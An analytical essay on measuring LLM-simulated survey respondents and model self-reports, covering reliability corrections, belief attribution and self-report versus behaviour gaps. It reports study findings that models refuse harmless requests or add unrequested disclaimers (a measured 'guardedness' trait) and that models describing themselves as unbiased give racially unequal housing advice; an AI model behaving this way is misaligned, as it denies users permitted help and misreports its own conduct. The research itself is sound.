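Simulated people's answers usually correlate with one another more strongly than real people's do. One explanation is that error weakens the human correlations, and that the models show what those correlations would be without it.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, make the most direct case for this. They gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-item personality questionnaire and asked them to predict each person's answers on nine other scales, such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They then calculated the correlations between scales in the human data and in each model's data, and plotted the model's correlations against the human ones. If the two agreed perfectly, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and above 1 for every language model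 they tested. Even so, the human correlations explained 92% of the variation in Gemini's.

Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.75 for the human scales and 0.87 for the models' versions. When Liu and colleagues used the human alphas to correct the human correlations but left the models' correlations uncorrected, the slopes clustered around 1. They concluded that the models act as "idealized participants" who filter out the noise in people's answers.

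They support this with two further checks, both weak. They removed participants who had answered quickly, assuming these people had paid less attention, and correlations among the remaining 309 were about 8% stronger than in the full sample. This is in the right direction but far less than 42%. They also added random noise to the predictions of a simple linear regression and found that its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12, which only confirms the undisputed point that noise weakens correlations.

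The regression result also points to a different explanation, that the exaggeration comes from missing information about individuals. With little or no added noise, an ordinary regression exaggerated the correlations more than Gemini did. The regression included no notion of an ideal participant, but like the language models it had to predict everything from the same 20 answers. Suppose that neuroticism correlates at 0.6 with both anxiety and stress, and that this is the only reason anxiety and stress are related. They will correlate at 0.36. If someone predicts both from neuroticism alone, everyone with the same neuroticism gets the same two predictions, and the two predictions correlate perfectly. This would happen even if people answered without any error.

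The accuracy of the predictions helps to distinguish these explanations. If a model had recovered people's scores without the noise, its predictions should correlate with their reported scores at about √0.75, or 0.87. Gemini's correlated at 0.37 on average. The correction shows that human error is large enough to account for the excess, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause when the predictions match individual people's scores so weakly.

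Park and colleagues' data give another reason to doubt that error in people's answers explains why correlations are stronger in the simulations. The average strength of the correlation between two General Social Survey questions was 0.12 among people, 0.36 in simulations from demographic details, and 0.21 in the combined simulations. If both questions have a reliability of 0.73, correcting for error raises the human figure only to 0.16. For error to explain the 0.36, the questions would need a reliability of about 0.33, far below any estimate for this survey. Giving the model more information about each person also closed 60% of the gap, as one would expect if missing information was a large part of the problem.

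### How short scales change the result

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with different people and models and got a different result. Their 272 participants were Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires with 16 subscales. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to complete the others as that student, using each questionnaire in turn as the source. They tested 14 versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

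The smallest models' correlations were too weak, with slopes as low as 0.52, and the largest models' were too strong, with slopes as high as 1.53. When Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations between whole questionnaires, the models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39.

But the same correction gave very different results for the 16 subscales, depending on which ones they included:

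| Human measures compared | Pairs | Average corrected slope, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116 to 120 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62 to 66 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.26 |

The models appear to understate the true correlations by a fifth across all the subscales, but they overstate them by nearly a third across only the most reliable ones.

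The problem comes mainly from four of the five personality subscales, which have only two items each and alphas of 0.30 to 0.60. Alpha for agreeableness was 0.30, so its two items correlated at only about 0.18. If two subscales with an alpha of 0.30 correlate at 0.20, the correction raises this to 0.67. The short questionnaire's designers relied on retest reliability rather than alpha. Two items that measure different aspects of agreeableness may correlate weakly even if people answer both in the same way every time, so alpha understates their reliability and the correction raises the correlation too much.

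Hsu and colleagues therefore prefer the results from the reliable subscales and the whole questionnaires, and conclude that the exaggeration is real. Their criticism of the low alphas is convincing, but the results they prefer have problems too. The strictest cut-off leaves only ten of about 120 pairs, so the slope may have risen partly because those ten pairs involve different traits. The whole-questionnaire analysis calculates a single alpha for each questionnaire, including one that covers five separate personality traits. A total score that combines traits such as extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism doesn't measure anything in particular, so its alpha is hard to interpret.

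The two studies also used different models, and Liu and colleagues always started from the personality questionnaire. Neither study had retest data from its participants. Asking the same students the same questions two weeks later would give reliabilities that don't depend on how similar the items are, and would make it much clearer which of the five slopes to believe.

### Correcting one side or both

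Both studies corrected only the human correlations. Hsu and colleagues justify this by saying that models have no counterpart to subject-level measurement error. In their experiment the software always took the most probable answer, so a second run would normally have given identical results. If reliability means agreement between repeated runs, the models' reliability was 1 and their correlations needed no correction.

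Alpha, though, falls whenever the items of a scale don't vary together, whether because of lapses of attention or genuine differences between the items. The models' answers vary between items too, so a researcher who uses alpha on the human side should also use it on the model side. Across the nine scales that Liu and colleagues had the models predict, Gemini's slope was 1.41. If every scale had the average alpha, correcting the human correlations would reduce the slope to 1.41 × 0.75, or 1.06. Correcting Gemini's correlations too would raise it to 1.06 / 0.87, or 1.22, leaving about half of the original excess over 1.

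The right correction depends on how researchers will use the answers. If they want to learn how strongly two traits are related in people, and will take the model's correlation at face value, they need to correct only the human correlation. If they want to know whether the traits themselves are too closely related in the model's answers, they need to correct both correlations. If they plan to analyse simulated answers in place of a real survey, they should correct neither, because a realistic substitute would contain error just as real survey data do. By that last standard, Gemini's correlations are about 40% too strong, whatever the reason.

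Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, corrected for unreliability in both the human averages and the model estimates, without using alpha. They had ratings of the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations, from 25,422 people in 90 societies. They asked four models to estimate each society's average rating. For each scenario, they correlated the estimates with the real averages across the societies.

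To find the reliability of the real averages, they split each society's respondents into two halves, correlated the two sets of averages, and used the Spearman-Brown formula to project the result to the full sample. The models had answered every question five times, and they compared the average of the first two answers with the average of the next two.

| | Reliability of the model's estimates | Average correlation | Corrected correlation |
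|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The human ceiling was 0.90, the square root of the averages' reliability. All four models scored far below it, so sampling error in the survey can't be why they did badly.

Correcting the model side made more difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude were almost level before the correction, and correcting only the human side would leave them that way, at about 0.27 and 0.26. Correcting both sides puts GPT-5.4 clearly ahead, because its answers varied more between calls. Its corrected score of 0.33 estimates how well it would do if someone averaged its answers over infinitely many calls. That helps in judging what information the model contains, but anyone who makes five calls will get estimates that correlate at 0.24.

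The models also estimated the differences between societies at less than half the size found in the surveys. After Eriksson and colleagues removed the sampling noise from the survey figures, the models' estimates were still only 47% to 54% of the corrected differences. As with the personality scores, a corrected correlation wouldn't have revealed this underestimation.

### Errors of level and errors on single questions

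Random error in people's answers can't explain why a model's average is too high or too low, because the errors cancel out in a large enough sample. They weaken correlations but don't move the expected average. Lyu and Thompson (2026) rely on this in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, which compares 33 setups of models that grade AI-written work with ratings by people experienced in the relevant occupation. The people found 61.1% of the work acceptable, while the models' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Every model grader's average differed significantly from the human average, typically by more than a point on a nine-point scale.

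The human averages for individual occupations were very unreliable, with an estimated split-half reliability of 0.093. Even a perfect grader would correlate with them at only about 0.30, so a weak correlation there says little about the grader. It would be wrong to use the same excuse for the graders' severity. (A percentage above a cut-off is a partial exception. If a piece of work deserves 6.5 and the pass mark is 7, random error will push some of its ratings over the mark, so noise can change the share that passes without changing the average.)

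A simulation can also be useless on some questions even if it does well on average over many. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, examined this with Twin-2K-500, a dataset that pairs the answers of more than 2,000 people with GPT-4o's simulations of the same people. They wanted to know how many human interviews the simulations could save. Their method uses interviews with a limited number of people to correct the simulations' average error, and gives the simulated answers more weight the better they track individual differences.

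If the simulated answers correlate with the real ones at r, and there are plenty of simulated answers, the best weighting reduces the variance that the interviews have to deal with to

remaining variance = Var(human answers) × (1 − r²)

The best weight was zero on 26 of the 68 questions in Twin-2K-500, although average agreement between people and simulations was relatively high. This can happen when most people give the same answer. If 90% of people say yes and the model says yes for everybody, agreement is 90%, but the model's answers don't help identify the other 10%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated answers to a large American election survey, the best weight was zero on 40 of 133 questions.

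The practical gains were therefore small. With the same number of interviews for every question, adding the simulated answers reduced the squared error of the estimates by 3.6% in Twin-2K-500 and 1.5% in the election survey. The reductions rose to 11.4% and 10.5% when Ye and Yoganarasimhan moved interviews towards the questions where the simulations helped least. They could do this because a question's difficulty was very stable between rounds of the survey and partly predictable from its wording. This stability also indicates that the simulations fail on particular questions, and that the failures are not just due to chance in one set of interviews.

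The formula for the remaining variance requires the uncorrected correlation, because real respondents will answer inconsistently and a statistical correction can't make their interviews more precise. If Park and colleagues' figure of 0.64 held for a question, the simulations would leave 59% of the variance unexplained, and a survey would need 59% as many people for the same precision. Using the corrected 0.74 would suggest 45%, and the survey would be too small.

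### Repeated runs and model updates

Correcting a model's side requires its reliability, and researchers can usually measure that more easily than a person's. With people, Heise's method needs three interviews to separate error from real change:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

A downloaded model's weights stay the same between runs, so its true scores can't change if the instructions and settings also stay the same. All three correlations then estimate the same reliability ρ, and the formula gives ρ × ρ / ρ = ρ, which makes the third run unnecessary. A researcher can also reword the questions between runs and know that the true scores haven't changed, which is impossible with people. The reliability then covers error from wording as well as from random draws.

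Suppose a commercial provider updates its model between the second and third runs, and the old and new versions' true scores correlate at s. If both versions have reliability ρ, then r12 is ρ, while r23 and r13 are both ρ × s. The formula still gives the correct reliability, and dividing r13 by that reliability gives s.

However, an update can easily change the reliability too. Suppose the old version has a reliability of 0.90 and the new one 0.60, with the true scores unchanged. The two runs of the old version correlate at 0.90, and each correlates with the run of the new version at √(0.90 × 0.60), or 0.73. Heise's method gives the correct reliability for the old version, 0.90, but it puts the stability at 0.73 / 0.90, or about 0.82, because it counts the new version's extra randomness as a change of opinion.

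Running each version twice solves this. The two runs of the old version give its reliability, the two runs of the new version give the other, and Spearman's correction does the rest:

stability = correlation between versions / √(old reliability × new reliability)

In the example, the corrected value is 0.73 / √(0.90 × 0.60), or about 1, as it should be. The researcher has to make the extra run before the old version of the model becomes unavailable, which may mean routinely running everything twice.

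A provider that withdraws an update can also break Heise's assumption that the first state affects the third only through the second. If the first and third runs use the same version and the second uses another, with a reliability of 0.90 throughout and a correlation of 0.80 between the versions' true scores, then r12 and r23 are 0.72 and r13 is 0.90. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.58 and a stability of 1.56, which is impossible, so the mistake is obvious. But an update that moves every simulated person half a point in the same direction leaves all the correlations unchanged, so researchers would only notice it by comparing the averages.

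## What stable answers do and do not show about belief

After removing error from a score, a researcher still has to establish what the score measures. If a model gives the same opinion a hundred times, the researcher must still decide whether the model believes it. On a dispositional account, a model believes something if it has a lasting tendency that appears in its answers to different wordings of a question, its answers to related questions, and its behavior when nobody is asking for its opinion. This account makes no claim about inner experience.

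Beliefs make answers stable, but so do other things, so a model's stable answers do not prove that it has a belief. How strong the evidence is depends on how often a model without the belief would answer just as steadily.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain belief, and expects a model with that belief to pass the consistency test 90% of the time. A pass raises the probability to 75%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), if a model without the belief would pass 30% of the time, but only to 53% if such a model would pass 80% of the time.

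The 80% may be closer to the truth for models on a simple retest. A temperature of 0, a tendency to choose the second option or a questionnaire memorised during training can each keep a model's answers the same. Developers may also have trained the model to describe itself in a particular way. A person who answers again after ten days has fewer ways to be consistent without an opinion, so consistent answers are better evidence of an opinion in a person than in a model. Researchers can make a pass more informative by shuffling the options and rewording the items, since a model without the belief is then less likely to pass.

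How strongly unstable answers count against belief depends on how often a model with the belief would fail. In the example, a model with the belief fails 10% of the time. If a model without it fails 70% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of belief from 50% to 12.5%. But if the question is so vague that even a model with the belief fails half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 42%, which is too small a drop to conclude that the model has no opinion.

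### No opinion or a noisy question

Converse blamed people's unstable answers on a lack of opinions, and Achen blamed vague questions. Either could be true of a model, whose answers also vary because the software draws them at random. The table shows two invented models answering three wordings of a yes-or-no question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes to wording 1 | 70% | 98% |
| Says yes to wording 2 | 68% | 96% |
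| Says yes to wording 3 | 72% | 16% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer twice, same wording | 58% | 87% |
| Same answer twice, different wordings | 58% | 43% |

Model A is the better candidate for having a view, although Model B does much better on a retest. Model A's individual answers vary, but it leans towards yes to the same degree however the question is worded. Model B gives a consistent answer to each wording, but that answer changes from one wording to another. A researcher who looked only at the retest, or only at the average, would miss this difference.

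A stable average over many wordings does not by itself show that a model has an opinion, because an average nearly always settles eventually. If a model answered by tossing a coin, its average would settle at 50%, but this would not mean that the model was undecided. Researchers therefore need to know whether the averages settle at different values for different questions, and whether a fresh set of wordings would give the same values.

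One way to test whether a model has opinions or only reacts to wording is to take many questions, randomly split each question's wordings into two halves, average the model's answers in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. If the answers depend only on the wording, the correlation will stay low however many wordings there are. If the model has opinions and the wordings add noise, the correlation will rise as the researcher adds wordings, roughly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The test still needs balanced wordings and shuffled options, because a response habit could otherwise produce the same rise.

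If the halves agree, the model has some tendency that appears across all the wordings, but that tendency may be limited to one type of question. Hung's forced choices and points games, for example, gave nearly unrelated results.

Researchers need a different test to tell whether Model B's third wording is faulty. They could give all three wordings to people with strong views on the subject. If those people also reverse their answers, the third wording probably means something different, and Model B may have understood it correctly. If they don't, the instability comes from the model. Converse used much the same argument against Achen. Researchers can also clarify the question and see whether the model's answers become steadier. Steadier answers would support Achen's explanation, although a clearer question might also give a model without an opinion a stronger hint about which answer to choose.

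### Sexism and racism scores against behaviour

Reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with behaviour, but even a perfectly reliable score can have zero correlation with behaviour.

Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 16 of their 17 models, leaving out Centaur because it didn't follow the instructions for the practical tasks well enough. To measure sexism in behaviour, they had each model write reference letters for 24 women, all named Kelly, and 24 men, all named Joseph. The two groups had the same ages and occupations, such as student, chef and athlete.

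They then counted words from five lists in the letters. People tend to use the words in three of the lists (leadership, ability and outstanding achievement) more about men, and those in the other two (warmth and diligence) more about women. For each list, Jung and colleagues calculated how much higher the odds of such words were in letters for the gender associated with that list than in letters for the other gender, then averaged the five ratios. An average above 1 means the letters followed the stereotypes. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

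To measure racism, they asked each model to pick five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 for someone moving to a large American city. The requests were identical except that the person was white in one and Black in the other. Each neighbourhood had an opportunity index that combined seven local statistics, including income, unemployment and poverty. The racism score was the average index of the neighbourhoods recommended to white users minus the average for Black users. It ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

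On both subjects, the models that gave less prejudiced answers on the questionnaire tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score on the questionnaire, but its letters had the highest sexism score of all 16 models. Jung and colleagues also asked the models for advice on 227 moral dilemmas. How far the advice favoured values such as fairness or loyalty had at best a weak positive correlation with the matching questionnaire scores.

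Yet scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). A researcher with only the questionnaires would have found that the answers were fairly stable under rewording and correlated as psychological theory predicts.

Random error is a poor explanation for the negative correlations, because it pulls correlations towards zero and doesn't reverse their sign. The behavioural scores were also fairly repeatable. The published averages and standard deviations over five runs imply a reliability of about 0.8 for the letters and 0.99 for the housing advice. But with 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 or −0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the weaker results may mean only that there was no relationship.

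Both behavioural measures also have problems. The printed list of warmth words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". English uses "her" where it would use either "him" or "his" for a man, so a letter about Kelly contains more words from the list than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph. If the software counted these pronouns, some of the measured sexism is due only to English grammar.

The housing scores may partly reflect what each model has learned about local geography. A model can't steer Black users towards poor neighbourhoods without information about which ones are poor, and Gemma 3 1B may lack it. Jung and colleagues noticed that within a family of models, the larger ones tended to give less racist answers on the questionnaire and more unequal housing advice. Larger models may have learned both the socially acceptable answers and the local geography. That would produce a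 negative correlation across models even if the questionnaire measured nothing that affects how any of them chooses neighbourhoods.

The housing result is still strong evidence against taking the questionnaire answers at face value. Fifteen of the 16 models recommended clearly better neighbourhoods to white users, including models with low racism scores. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. A model could then reject prejudiced statements every time because it has learned how to respond to them, with little effect on its advice.

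### A questionnaire written for models

These failures might have arisen because the researchers used human concepts. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing a new questionnaire about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. One item reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The questionnaire had 240 such statements, which the models rated from 1 to 5, and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

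Contreras identified the questionnaire's traits through factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, rather than choosing them in advance. The analysis produced five traits based on 100 of the statements: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity.

By the usual standards, the reliability was excellent. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the five traits, and the models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or more. These figures are high partly because each score averages at least ten items and 15 runs. They also cover only repeats of the same wording, because Contreras didn't test paraphrases.

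To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the same five traits. The table compares the models' descriptions of themselves with those ratings. The middle column is the highest correlation that the reliability of the two measures allows:

| Trait | Correlation with human ratings | Highest possible | Corrected for unreliability |
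|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.18 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Even if the true average were 0.18, correcting it for unreliability would raise it only to about 0.28.

Guardedness is the most informative case because people agreed most about it, so the models clearly differed in how cautious they were. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 2.0 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

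The results for single traits are much less certain than the average. With only 25 models, the confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even the one apparent success could be chance. The behaviour came from just 20 requests, four for each trait, and other requests might have brought out the traits better. But the human ratings can't be the whole problem, because the models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote.

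Contreras also compared the questionnaire's statements with its scenarios, which were meant to measure the same tendencies, and found an average correlation of −0.07 across models. Both formats asked the models to report what they would do, so the difficulty of rating behaviour cannot explain the mismatch. Contreras suggests that survey questions may put models into a "survey-taking" persona. If so, the stable scores reflect how a model answers one kind of question.

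Using AI judges can hide such a failure. Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies, and their ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the tested models' self-descriptions, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness accurately. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive, but it is a good reason to include human judges or to measure behaviour by something countable.

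### Human self-reports and behaviour

People don't always do what they say either. Allan Wicker's 1969 review of studies that measured both attitudes and actions found correlations rarely above 0.30. A 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies by Stephen Kraus put the average at 0.38. The 0.40 for verbosity is ordinary by that standard, and it would be unfair to dismiss a model's self-report because its correlation with behavior is well below 1.

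The average of 0.09 is low even by human standards, though the comparison is rough. The human studies covered many attitudes and looked at differences between people, while Contreras looked at differences between 25 models, many of which had similar training. The negative correlations for sexism and racism are harder to explain this way. Jung and colleagues cite studies in which people with more sexist attitudes judged female job applicants more harshly, as one would expect if the questionnaire measured something that affects behaviour.

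Ai and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with responses to everyday situations. The comparison doesn't help here because both were self-reports, and nobody observed what the people or models did.

The human figures show that a gap between words and actions doesn't rule out belief. Someone may sincerely think they should save money and still spend it. But we usually know much more about a person than their questionnaire answers. We can ask for their reasons, see whether they feel bad about overspending, and watch what they do when saving is easy. If the only evidence that a model holds a belief is its answer to a questionnaire, and its behaviour suggests otherwise, there is little reason to give the answer more weight than the behaviour.

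We can therefore attribute a belief to a model that answers for itself only if the leaning behind its answers survives changes that don't alter the question. Individual answers may still vary, as Model A's do. If the leaning reverses whenever the wording changes, attributing a belief to the model doesn't help anyone predict what it will say next. Stability isn't sufficient, because the models that described themselves consistently to Contreras mostly didn't behave as they had described. A stronger case for belief would need the same leaning to appear in several question formats, in the model's reasoning about related matters, and in tasks that don't mention the subject directly.

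### Steady simulations that fail on real people

When a model simulates survey respondents, nobody needs to decide what it believes, because it is answering as someone else. *Probable but Not Valid* calls simulated answers valid for a particular use if they support the same interpretations as human answers would, and even very stable answers can fail this test.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored their 37 models from 0 to 1 on how closely 100 simulated Lithuanian employees resembled the full human sample of 263. The score combined the spread of the answers, the correlations between items, Cronbach's alpha, the differences between groups such as managers and other staff, and an indirect effect of employees' attitudes on their performance. They also scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model and draws random respondents whose answers reproduce how often people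 choose each answer and how strongly those answers correlate.

The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814. The copula scored 0.824, even though the researchers fitted it only to the 163 employees the models were not simulating. The real answers of the 100 simulated employees scored 0.886. The copula had an advantage because it learned from real answers to the same questionnaire, while the models were given only a profile of each employee. But a researcher who already has 163 completed questionnaires gains little or nothing on this score by using a language model.

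The same researchers' follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 text-generating models, and the best was still only level with the copula. It also found that a second sample of 100 real employees scored below the best models. The score can therefore compare a model with a statistical baseline, but with samples this small it can't show that a model is better or worse than a fresh group of people. (The original 100 employees had an advantage too, since their own answers were part of the sample used for comparison.)

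A more practical test is whether conclusions drawn from simulated people hold for real ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression that predicts an employee's work performance from their attitudes to change and their engagement with work. They fitted it once to 70% of the real employees and once to each model's simulated employees, then tested every version on the remaining 30% of the real employees. They measured success by

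R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always predicting the average)

The regression fitted to real people had an R² of 0.28. Those fitted to simulated people averaged −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Four of the 37 models matched the human figure, and 20 had a negative R².

A model can get the relationship between attitudes and performance right and still have a negative R². If a regression with an R² of 0.28 kept the right slopes but all its predictions shifted by 0.65 standard deviations in the same direction, its R² would fall by 0.65², or about 0.42, to −0.14. Simulated answers were on average about half a point lower on the scale than real ones, so an error of this kind probably explains part of the failure. A researcher could correct it with a small human sample. However, the simulated data also produced relationships that did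 not appear in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked seven indirect effects for which the human data gave no evidence, and four were statistically significant in the combined simulated data.

Stability was a poor predictor of how well a model matched the human data. In a test with 20 repeats, four models shared the highest intraclass correlation, 0.93. Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Plus, were among the four models that matched the human regression. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had the lowest and third-lowest scores for resemblance to the human sample.

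For simulated people, too much stability is itself an error, and it can spoil a study. Suppose a researcher uses a simulated panel to decide how many people to interview before and after a training course. If σ² is the variance of the answers and r is the correlation between the two interviews, the variance of the change in people's answers is

2σ²(1 − r)

The required sample size is proportional to this variance, which is 0.44σ² at the human reference value of 0.78 that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use, but only 0.14σ² at 0.93. Using 0.93, the researcher would recruit about a third as many people as the study needs and could easily miss a real effect of the course.
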